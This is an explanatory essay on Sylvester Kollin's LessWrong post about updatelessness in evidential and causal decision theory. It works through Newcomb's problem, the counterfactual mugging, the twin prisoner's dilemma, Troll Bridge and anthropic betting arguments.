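# Sylvester Kollin's "Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT"

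## What the post asks, and the decision theories it starts from

*Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* is an essay in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result from its choice. Sylvester Kollin published it in 2022 on LessWrong, an internet forum where much unorthodox decision theory first appears. He was then working with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a very large scale. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists him as a doctoral student at Stockholm University. In September 2022 he also wrote two LessWrong posts on functional decision theory, a newer theory described below.

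Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the two standard accounts of rational choice. In their usual forms, both hold that an agent should choose based on everything it has learned so far. Updatelessness is the contrary idea that an agent should stick to the plan that looked best before its evidence came in, even if the evidence now makes the plan look bad. Most people encounter the idea as part of updateless decision theory (UDT), which also changes several other things. Kollin asks how updatelessness relates to EDT and CDT by themselves. In particular, he asks whether someone who already accepts one of them can simply add updatelessness, and what reason they would have to do so.

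### Two kinds of "if"

EDT and CDT both score an act by its expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes, puts a number on how good each one is, and takes an average weighted by probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. Write *a* for an act, *e* for whatever the agent has observed, *o* for an outcome and *u*(*o*) for its utility. Then:

EDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *e*) × *u*(*o*)

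CDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *e*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over all the outcomes. In the EDT formula the bar means "given that": the agent supposes it has learned that it does *a*, and lets this change its beliefs about anything the act is evidence for. The "do" in the CDT formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It treats the act as something set from outside, cutting every causal influence that runs into the act and keeping those that run out of it. Beliefs about things the act cannot cause therefore stay where they were. (Other accounts of causation give other versions of CDT, but Pearl's is the usual one in this literature.)

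The two formulas usually agree. The famous exception is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take both.

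For an agent who follows EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

An agent who follows CDT reasons that the box is already full or empty. If it is full with probability *p*, taking only that box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both.

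The EDT calculation requires the 99% to be the right figure given everything the agent knows, including what it knows about its own leanings. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski of MIRI argued that if an EDT agent can foresee its own choice at least as well as the predictor can, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box, and it will learn to take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. If the predictor is perfect, the EDT agent still takes only one. Demski thinks real disagreements between EDT and CDT are harder to find than people suppose. The textbook version of the problem stipulates the 99%, which avoids this difficulty.

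### Policies, priors and the counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, you see nothing relevant before you choose, so the question of whether to act on new evidence doesn't come up. To discuss that question, we need two more terms and a problem in which you observe something relevant before choosing.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes the relevant observations. A policy specifies an act for each possible observation. Suppose you will hear a forecast of either rain or sun, and can then carry an umbrella or leave it at home. There are two acts but four policies: always carry it, never carry it, carry it only if the forecast is rain, and carry it only if the forecast is sun.

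With umbrellas it makes no difference whether you pick a policy in advance or wait for the forecast and pick an act. By the prior, a policy is worth

P(rain forecast) × (value of what it prescribes then) + P(sun forecast) × (value of what it prescribes then)

and each half of the sum depends only on the act prescribed in that half. You can maximise the halves one at a time. Maximising the half that belongs to the forecast you actually heard is just what an ordinary agent does when it updates its beliefs and then acts. This is why updating normally looks like plain good sense, and why nobody needs a special theory for umbrellas.

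The argument fails if your payoff after one observation depends on what you would have done after a different one, as in the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. You know all of this and that the predictor is honest. The coin lands tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

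Take the two policies first. You have no choice to make after heads, so they are "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". By the prior, with a predictor that never errs:

- pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refuse on tails: $0

Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is more than 50.5% accurate, assuming it is equally accurate about payers and refusers.

Once the agent has seen tails, heads has probability zero and drops out of the calculation, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An EDT agent evaluates paying by conditioning on tails and on its own paying, while a CDT agent considers what paying would cause. Both arrive at the same values, so both refuse. The two theories' disagreement over Newcomb's problem doesn't matter here.

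Both agents would nevertheless have seen a reason to commit to paying beforehand, so *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, calls the two theories dynamically inconsistent. But the agents differ in when they would commit. Suppose the predictor scans the agent and runs a simulation of it. An EDT agent will commit to paying at any time before it learns how the coin fell, because it sees its decision as evidence about what the simulation does. A CDT agent will commit only before the scan, while doing so can still affect the simulation. Between the scan and the toss, it will decline, because it can no longer affect the prediction and a promise to pay just adds an expected loss of 0.5 × $100 = $50.

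These verdicts assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is the simulated copy, being asked for $100 inside the predictor's model. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may pay for ordinary reasons under either theory.

The counterfactual mugging feels different from Newcomb's problem, and Demski explains why in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In some problems, reasoning from an earlier standpoint leaves you better off in the situation you are actually in. In the counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a version of you who saw heads, and by the time you choose, you no longer believe that this person exists. Whether the plan counts as an improvement depends entirely on the prior, and paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of heads is above about 1%.

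Threats have the same structure as cases with predictors and simulations, though it is easier to see in those cases. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only add to her losses, and standard game theory counts it as irrational. Yet if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, being such a person may be worth the occasional loss.

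### Updatelessness and UDT

An updateful agent chooses each act using the probabilities it holds at the time, while an updateless agent acts on the policy that is best by its prior, even after observations have changed its beliefs. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski last edited in May 2026, makes the same distinction based on whether the probabilities used to *evaluate* acts change over time. An updateless agent still uses its observations to determine which part of its policy to carry out. In the counterfactual mugging, it sees that the coin landed tails and does what its policy prescribes for tails, without re-evaluating the policy.

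This definition doesn't specify what kind of "if" to use in scoring a policy, or what sort of thing the agent is. UDT, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in August 2009, combines updatelessness with a second idea, that an agent chooses the output of its own algorithm. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running your decision procedure, then on this view you choose what that procedure outputs both in your own head and in the model the predictor ran yesterday.

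Dai's first version also shows why it matters to score whole policies. Now called UDT 1.0, it took the EDT formula and dropped the observations from it, but still chose acts one by one. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case where this goes wrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and offers you $10 or $20. They also simulate what you would have said had the coin landed the other way, and give you nothing if the two answers differ. You should say $20 whichever way the coin lands. But a UDT 1.0 agent deciding what to say after heads has to guess what it says after tails. If it treats the two answers as independent and gives the other one less than a one-third chance of being $20, it will say $10. UDT 1.1 corrects this by comparing the four policies directly, and always gets the $20.

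A theory can also use the algorithm idea without being updateless. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), from 2010, the agent reasons as though it determined the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, but it still updates on what it sees, so it refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced TDT in 2017 with functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent considers what would follow if its decision algorithm gave a certain output.

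In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, laid these choices out as a cube with three independent axes: whether you identify with your algorithm or with a physical object, whether you evaluate options as EDT or CDT does, and whether you are updateful or updateless. This gives eight possible theories, several of which already have names.

| What the agent takes itself to be | Kind of "if" | Updateful | Updateless |
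|---|---|---|---|
| A physical object | Conditional | EDT | Updateless EDT |
| A physical object | Causal | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| An algorithm | Conditional | No settled name | UDT with conditionals |
| An algorithm | Counterfactual | TDT | UDT with logical counterfactuals; FDT as usually presented |

A logical counterfactual, in the bottom row, is a claim about what would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it might not actually give.

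On this layout, moving from plain CDT to FDT adds both the algorithm idea and updatelessness. If FDT does better in some problem, that alone doesn't show which change was responsible. In Newcomb's problem the algorithm idea is enough, so TDT gets the million without being updateless. In the counterfactual mugging, FDT does better because it is updateless.

Demski thought the cube slightly too coarse. Someone might accept that they control every running copy of their algorithm and still think in terms of single acts, so he would split the algorithm side into control over all your instances and control over your policy. That prompted Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, to ask for a case that separates an agent who evaluates policies but updates from one who is fully updateless. Demski answered with the counterfactual mugging. An agent that compares "pay on tails" with "refuse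 on tails" after seeing tails and updating values the policies at −$100 and $0, so it refuses. Evaluating policies leads an agent to pay only if it evaluates them using its prior.

The same conversation shows how unsettled the vocabulary was a year before Kollin wrote. Carlsmith had treated FDT as roughly updateless CDT. Demski said that FDT might or might not be updateless. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that the 2017 paper was meant to endorse the algorithm idea and updatelessness while staying neutral on the kind of "if", but had failed to make this clear. The participants also disagreed on substance. Garrabrant reported a general consensus around MIRI and LessWrong in favour of updatelessness. Demski called it a live debate and pointed out a basic problem for UDT, which is choosing a prior and deciding how much of what you know to leave out of it. People still disagree about what kind of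 question this is. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that academics and LessWrong writers partly disagree about what the project of decision theory is.

UDT covers two of the cells in the table. Dai leaned towards conditionals, as in EDT, applied to an agent that is uncertain what its own algorithm will output, and he did not share FDT's emphasis on counterfactuals derived from a causal graph. Kollin therefore uses two names, UEDT for UDT with conditionals and UCDT for UDT with logical counterfactuals. Neither is simply EDT or CDT without updating, and even removing the updating takes some care. *Conditioning on Conditionals* explains that an updateless EDT agent wants to condition on the fact that it *would* take a certain act given certain observations, without conditioning on the observations,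 and that it is not obvious what that conditional should look like.

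## How updatelessness can be added to EDT and to CDT

To make either theory updateless, you drop the observation *e* from its formula and score a whole policy in place of an act. What remains open is which kind of "if" to attach to the policy. Kollin's UEDT and UCDT both build on UDT 1.1, which compares policies directly. Write π for a policy:

UEDT: value of π = Σ P(*o* | π) × *u*(*o*)

UCDT: value of π = Σ P(π □→ *o*) × *u*(*o*)

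Updateless CDT: value of π = Σ P(*o* | do(π)) × *u*(*o*)

A UEDT agent supposes it has learned that its algorithm outputs π, and adjusts its beliefs about anything correlated with that fact. The box and arrow in the second line stand for the logical counterfactual "if the algorithm were to output π, then *o* would result." The third line is ordinary CDT applied to policies. It treats the agent as a physical object and changes only what the agent's policy can physically cause.

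UCDT and updateless CDT give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor ran a copy of your algorithm yesterday, and you choose a policy this morning using this morning's probabilities. UCDT recommends taking one box, because the output you choose is also the output of yesterday's copy. Updateless CDT recommends taking both, because your choice this morning can't affect what happened yesterday. It recommends taking one box only if you choose from a standpoint earlier than the prediction.

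The names are easy to mix up, and a commenter on Kollin's post seems to have done so. They wrote that the counterfactual kind of UDT is much closer to UEDT than to UCDT. They argued that people want UDT largely for cases in which others who know how you reason act in anticipation of your choices, so intervening on your own algorithm while leaving the rest of the world unchanged would be little use. Kollin replied that by UCDT he meant precisely UDT with logical counterfactuals, and asked whether the commenter was thinking of CDT plus updatelessness. The objection has some force against CDT plus updatelessness.

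The same commenter parodied the post's doubts about why anyone needs updatelessness by saying that CDT seems like a lot of work, so why not skip the modelling and do the first thing that comes to mind? Kollin wasn't sure he got the point, and asked whether it was that expected utility maximisation is just as poorly motivated. The commenter is right that having a simpler alternative is no argument against a theory. But a CDT agent can expect worse results by its own standards if it skips the modelling, whereas by those same standards it loses by paying in the counterfactual mugging after seeing tails.

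The commenter also hoped to find a positive argument for UDT in Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and expected utility maximisation from a few assumptions about rational preference. One assumption is that your preference between two acts in some event doesn't depend on what you would do if the event didn't happen. This can fail in the game where you win $10 or $20 only if your answers after heads and after tails match. You prefer to say $20 after heads if you would say $20 after tails, but $10 if you would say $10 after tails. This problem doesn't arise if you count whole policies as the acts, since each policy has a fixed payoff of $20, $10 or nothing. The commenter suspected that Savage's assumptions require UDT, but had not found a simple way to argue it. Kollin thought it sounded difficult and wanted to read more.

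EDT can also be extended in more ways than CDT. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that alternate between acting and observing, and finds two natural extensions of EDT but only one of CDT. An evidential agent can condition on its next act or on its whole policy, and the two may be evidence for different things. UEDT conditions on the whole policy. An updateless agent that still chose single acts could try conditioning on "I would do this if I saw that" for all its copies at once, including the one in the predictor's head. But *Conditioning on Conditionals* points out that the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

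### When the agent becomes updateless

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a 2017 post, Abram Demski defines an updateless agent as one that uses some other decision theory to choose its policy as soon as it is born. The result is updateless CDT if that theory is CDT, and updateless EDT if it is EDT. Human readers of decision theory can't do this, because they start out updateful and convert later. When they convert matters much more for CDT than for EDT.

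*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2023, uses "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT" for agents that started with CDT or EDT and then became updateless. Each used its original theory to commit, at one moment, to whatever policies looked best then. Suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging makes its prediction on Monday, the agent becomes updateless on Tuesday, and the coin is tossed on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a CDT agent expects to lose $50 by committing to pay, since the commitment can't change the prediction. An EDT agent still treats its choice as evidence about what the predictor expected. Son of CDT therefore refuses to pay, and Son of EDT pays.

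For the EDT agent, converting must still be evidence about the prediction given everything else the agent knows. If it has long known that it would convert, converting tells it nothing new about the prediction. And if both agents had seen the coin land tails before Tuesday, neither would have a reason to pay after converting, because neither theory would have recommended the commitment by then. So an agent that starts from CDT gets commitments that cover only predictions made after it converts, while one that starts from EDT can get commitments that also cover earlier predictions, provided it doesn't yet know the coin's result.

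### Cooperation between agents that are only similar

UCDT appears to escape this dependence on dates, because an algorithm's output is a mathematical fact. But it relies on logical counterfactuals, and in September 2022 Kollin argued in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that these are brittle, because they connect agents that run exactly the same algorithm but fail for agents that are merely similar.

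In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A UCDT agent playing an exact copy of itself reasons that both players will do whatever its algorithm outputs, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

Now suppose the other player runs a different algorithm whose choice matches yours 90% of the time, whichever choice you make. With conditionals:

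- cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

A UEDT agent therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever the probability of a match is above two-thirds. A UCDT agent considers what would happen if its own algorithm gave a different output. The other player's algorithm is a separate mathematical object, so its output would not change. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for any *p*, as it is for a plain CDT agent.

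Kollin thinks real agents will nearly always be in this second situation, because no realistic agent implements ideal UDT. A real agent will estimate expected utilities by sampling, use shortcuts for planning problems it can't solve, and generally act a bit differently from any other agent. Kollin pictures the ideal theory as a common cause of the two approximations. Changing the output of one approximation doesn't change the other, though learning about one is still evidence about the other.

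A UCDT agent could reply that the other player might be running exactly the same approximation. With the payoffs above, it would cooperate only if it gave this a probability of more than one third. Kollin considers that hopeless, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the smallest difference breaks the link.

Kollin also discusses a cleverer repair, in which each player chooses as if it were setting the ideal theory's output. Since both players know that their approximations derive from that theory, each might thereby partly set the other's output. He answers that this fails when both players do it. Each imagines itself to be the ideal agent facing an approximator, and expects the approximator, who is also imagining itself to be ideal, to cooperate. So both defect.

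In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say the FDT agent cooperates with its twin because both follow the same course of reasoning. Kollin accepts this explanation when the twin is a perfect psychological copy but finds it misleading otherwise. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, extends the reasoning to a twin running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. Kollin criticizes this more strongly, because he could find no explanation there of why a close approximation should be enough.

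How much the argument proves depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Kollin treats a decision theory as one large table of situations and acts, so two tables that differ in a single entry are different logical statements. He uses this to answer the suggestion that two agents might both follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it elsewhere. The suggestion looks more plausible if the relevant object is just the output for this one game. A commenter made a related complaint that logical nodes in a causal model are practical constructions, which different agents may draw differently. That is fair, but a defender of UCDT has to explain how to draw them without simply adding a link wherever there is a correlation.

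Kollin doesn't think there is an objective measure by which one decision theory is better than another. He assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with similar opponents, and concludes that UEDT is preferable, all else equal, if you want such cooperation. Even two UEDT agents may fail to cooperate if they are too bad at approximating their theory to notice that their decisions are correlated.

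### XOR blackmail and Troll Bridge

All else may not be equal, because conditionals have well-known problems of their own. In XOR blackmail, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether it does, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. You receive the letter. An ordinary EDT agent pays, because given the letter, paying implies that there are no termites. A CDT agent refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

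Updatelessness removes the disagreement. Say the prior probability of termites is 1%, whatever your policy:

- pay if the letter comes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 expected loss
- refuse if the letter comes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 expected loss

The policy of paying affects only when the letter arrives, so a UEDT agent also refuses to pay. Demski had long regarded XOR blackmail as the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but he concluded in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that it gives no reason to prefer CDT if you are going to be updateless anyway.

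He then built a case in which updatelessness doesn't help EDT. Half of all robots enjoy smoking and gain 10 from it, and the other half would lose 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, a loss of 100, whether it smokes or not. The robots can learn their own preferences only from what they do. A CDT smoke-lover smokes, because smoking can't affect the list. An EDT smoke-lover almost never does, because smoking would be evidence that it is on the list. Updateless EDT does no better, because the robot has no earlier, more ignorant standpoint from which to choose. Demski admits that a robot this ignorant of itself is badly designed. A commenter reversed the example by choosing payoffs under which the EDT robot smokes and gains 10, while the CDT robot abstains because it expects to lose 40. Another commenter thought CDT was right in that case too.

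Troll Bridge puts conditionals under more pressure. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) sets out the problem, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing a bridge safely is worth +10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent chooses by conditional expected utility, with one extra rule: if it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. It needs some such rule because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero. Crossing because of this rule counts as dumb. The agent can now reason as follows:

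1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. If I cross anyway, it can't be because crossing looked better than staying. It must be because of the extra rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, and doesn't cross. It would make the same choice even if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

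This problem involves no observations to be updateless about, so it bears directly on the kind of "if". Kollin reports that people take UCDT to give the right answer, since a good logical counterfactual would let the agent suppose crossing without supposing that its own logic is broken. He finds the lesson unclear. One reason for caution is that nobody has a full account of logical counterfactuals, and Demski says Eisenstat's problem was first aimed at one proposed account. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that rationality constrains counterfactuals only loosely, much as it constrains probabilities. On that view, an agent can prove that crossing implies disaster and still cross, which blocks the argument.

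### Whether updatelessness comes apart from the rest

The discussion so far has treated the kind of "if" and the decision to stop updating as separate parts. Demski used to do the same. When a simple theory of counterfactuals did badly in some problem, he blamed the lack of updatelessness and didn't change the counterfactuals. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he argued that updatelessness "doesn't factor out".

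Kollin's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a small one holding $100 and a large one that may hold $1,000. A perfect predictor simulates you facing two full boxes, and fills the real large box only if the simulated you takes just that box. If you see two full boxes and assume that they are real, you can be certain you will take only the large one. Taking both then has probability zero, so conditioning on it is undefined. The natural repair is to allow that you might be in the simulation, where you would see two full boxes whatever you choose. But an agent that reasons this way in every problem can also pay in the counterfactual mugging while still updating on what it sees, so this repair to the counterfactuals also changes what updating amounts to.

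Demski then suggested that CDT and EDT could each reproduce UDT's choices if they adopted the right rule for reasoning about which copy of oneself one is. Wei Dai corrected him, pointing out that the combinations differ in how well an agent coordinates with itself. A comment under the post gives the example of a forgetful driver who passes two exits that look identical. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should keep going. But a CDT driver who assumes that its policy is to exit concludes that it must be at the first exit, and that if it drove on now it would leave at the second and get 0, so it exits. A driver who compares whole policies drives on, because always driving on is worth 2 and always exiting is worth 1.

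Demski no longer endorses the direction the post took, though he stands by most of its specific observations. The objection counts against explaining every failure of EDT or CDT as simply a failure to be updateless, but it doesn't make UEDT or UCDT incoherent, since both are updateless from the start. Demski hasn't settled on one replacement, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of UDT.

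### Relatives in academic philosophy

Philosophers had separately developed similar ideas. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter said this looked like the original UDT. Kollin replied that it lacks the idea of the agent as an algorithm and is closer to updateless EDT and updateless CDT, noting that Meacham discusses cohesive versions of both EDT and CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein observe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that cohesive decision theory and FDT both agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

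Kollin has also compared these theories with the CDT of Wolfgang Spohn, who argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Spohn's agent models its own deliberation as a cause of both its act and the prediction, so it can favour one-boxing on causal grounds, without logical counterfactuals.

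## Whether an agent should be updateless

Knowing how to make EDT or CDT updateless is not in itself a reason to do so. The case for updatelessness is much stronger in some decision problems than in others, depending largely on who receives the money.

### Who gets the benefit

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls a case "all-upside" if updateless reasoning benefits the agent that is deciding, and "mixed-upside" if it benefits other possible versions of that agent, as in the counterfactual mugging. His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor, while the predictor can't simulate the agent but can still deduce what it will do. If the agent runs its simulation before choosing, it learns whether the opaque box holds $1,000,000, and either way it gets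 $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that takes only the opaque box whatever its simulation shows gets $1,000,000.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that gives something up is also the one that gets rich, and it can see this without trusting a prior. Demski thinks a decision theory can handle such all-upside cases without paying the mugger, and gives asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, as an example. He doubts that any natural theory would pay the mugger but fail to handle all-upside cases. Agent Simulates Predictor is therefore a reason for some updatelessness, but not for paying the mugger.

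A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that finds the box empty and takes only that box has made its own situation impossible, since the predictor would have filled the box for such an agent. With the mugger, by contrast, you still exist whether you pay or refuse. Demski accepted this and restated his distinction. An all-upside choice rules out possible worlds in a way that is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble whose value depends on the odds.

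*Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* applies Demski's division to the two theories and also considers a multiverse version of the mugging. Suppose the coin is quantum and both results happen, in branches of equal weight, so that the version of you who saw heads is a real person. An EDT agent that cares equally about both branches will pay even after it sees tails and updates in the ordinary way on which branch it is in, because its paying is evidence that its counterpart gets $10,000. A selfish agent still refuses, and so does a CDT agent, which can't cause anything in the other branch. If the other result never happened anywhere, the EDT agent needs another reason to pay.

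### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano argues in *EDT with updating double counts* that some EDT agents have to be updateless even if they never meet a predictor. In his example, someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement X, which you think is 50% likely to be true. You have a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and its output is that X is true. Christiano thinks you should clearly bet as though X were 99% likely.

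Suppose, though, that the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you, each with its own calculator and the same choice, and that you care about the total winnings of all the copies. The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false, so at 99% confidence it looks terrible. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" on their calculators. If X is false, 0.01N copies do. All of them choose as you choose, so an EDT agent adds up their results:

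- using the prior: 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N
- after updating to 99%: 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = +$0.8801N

The agent that updates takes the bet. It uses the calculator's reliability twice, once to raise the probability of X and once to count 99 times as many bettors if X is true. It therefore bets at odds of 0.99² to 0.01², or 9,801 to 1, as though X were 99.99% likely. If an agent keeps its prior instead, it bets at 99 to 1, as Christiano wanted.

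EDT already counts the copies, so Christiano gives up the other step, updating on evidence. He argues that the usual justifications for updating amount to counting the observers who would see the evidence, or to showing which bets an agent should accept. The EDT calculation already does both. On his view, whether to be updateless "isn't really a free parameter in EDT", and what people call updated beliefs describe how the agent ends up betting.

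One commenter thought the agent should take the bet, and gave a variant that shows where the double counting comes from. In the variant, the copies that see "false" bet against X on the same terms. All N copies then bet, and together they lose $9.01N whether or not X is true, so even an agent that updates will refuse. Updating causes trouble only when the number of copies facing the bet depends on X.

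The argument also works only if the agent is impartial. Christiano is less sure about selfish agents, for whom he treats updatelessness as a question of values or identity. Two versions of you could both gain from a pact to care about each other's welfare, and because they start out the same, they are well placed to make one. That is a reason to make the pact early, but it doesn't show that a selfish agent who has already seen tails should act as though it had made the pact.

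### A defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni replied to this kind of argument in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). "Anthropic" updating means updating on facts about your own place in the world, such as being one of the copies whose calculator says "true". One rule he defends, the Self-Indication Assumption, raises the probability of a world in proportion to how many observers in it see what you see. The most cautious rule excludes only worlds in which nobody sees what you see. With enough copies, somebody sees "true" whether or not X is true, so under the cautious rule, seeing "true" gives you no evidence about X.

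Much of his paper deals with a related objection, that an EDT agent who updates like this will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday after tossing a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. With one convenient choice of stakes, the bets are:

| When | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
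| Sunday, before she sleeps | wins $17 | loses $14 |
| Each awakening | loses $19 | wins $6 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes, the Self-Indication Assumption makes tails twice as likely as heads. As an EDT agent, she also knows that if she accepts the second bet now, she accepts it at every awakening. She therefore values it at ⅓ × −$19 + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67, and takes it. But if she takes both bets, she loses $2 overall whichever way the coin lands.

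DiGiovanni answers that it depends on whether Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that the two bets together lose, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, then on waking she thinks tails is more likely, so the second bet looks good to her whether or not she took the first. Under EDT, an agent should choose the best available act, and a plan she might have made on Sunday is no longer available. He would treat the counterfactual mugging in the same way: an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance, but shouldn't pay if it was "born into" the problem.

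This answers the charge that the agent is exploitable, at least by anyone who lets it make commitments first, but it answers Christiano only partly. DiGiovanni says that how likely a world is and how many agents your choice settles there are separate considerations, so using both isn't a mistake. Whether that is right depends on what you learn from your own calculator. Suppose a bystander with no calculator shares your values and can veto the bets of every copy that sees "true". If she learns only that some copy sees "true", she learns nothing new, and she should veto. If she reads one of the N calculators at random and it says "true", she can correctly raise her credence in X to 99%, and she should let the bets go ahead. So DiGiovanni and Christiano disagree about whether seeing your own calculator is like reading one at random. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that it is, because absent other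 information you were equally likely to be any of the observers. Christiano's calculation treats seeing your own calculator as no evidence.

DiGiovanni also thinks it is odd to let a decision theory settle what to believe. The double counting disappears for an agent that follows CDT, and it can disappear for one that cares only about itself. An agent unsure about EDT, or about how altruistic to be, would therefore have to adjust its beliefs about the world to match its views on those questions. A commenter replied that such an odd result suggests one of the assumptions is false. Christiano answers that the odds at which you bet were never an input to the decision.

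Refusing to update can also go wrong. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people sit in separate cubicles. One of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket if a fair coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Everyone with a jacket may take a bet that, say, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose you have a jacket. If you don't update on that, care only about your own money and choose now, the bet looks worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But before the jackets were handed out, planning to accept if you got one was worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, a loss of 25 cents. An agent that updates gives heads a probability of 1 in 11 and refuses the bet.

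The example is evidence against keeping your old probabilities while still choosing one act at a time, but not against comparing whole policies from a standpoint where you don't know whether you will get a jacket, since that comparison also favors refusing. People have likewise drawn different conclusions from a 2017 case of Vincent Conitzer's, in which even an EDT agent that updates by the cautious rule takes a losing set of bets. DiGiovanni concludes that avoiding such losses can't be the test of how to update, while a commenter on Christiano's post concluded that EDT agents shouldn't update on observations at all.

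### Consistency without paying

People often argue for updatelessness on the grounds that EDT and CDT are dynamically inconsistent in the counterfactual mugging. Philosophers who study choice over time have a standard way for an agent to avoid breaking its own plans, called sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and considers only plans that it will carry out. Before the coin toss, it predicts that it would refuse to pay after tails, so it can't adopt a plan to pay. It plans to refuse instead, and when the coin lands tails, it refuses and keeps its $100. It is dynamically consistent in the sense that it never departs from its plan.

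Consistency alone therefore doesn't favour updatelessness, but the sophisticated agent does lose expected value. Before the prediction, it would pay up to $4,950, the prior value of the paying policy, for a device that forced it to pay later. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and later follows that plan because it adopted it. A resolute agent gets the $4,950 of expected value without buying a device.

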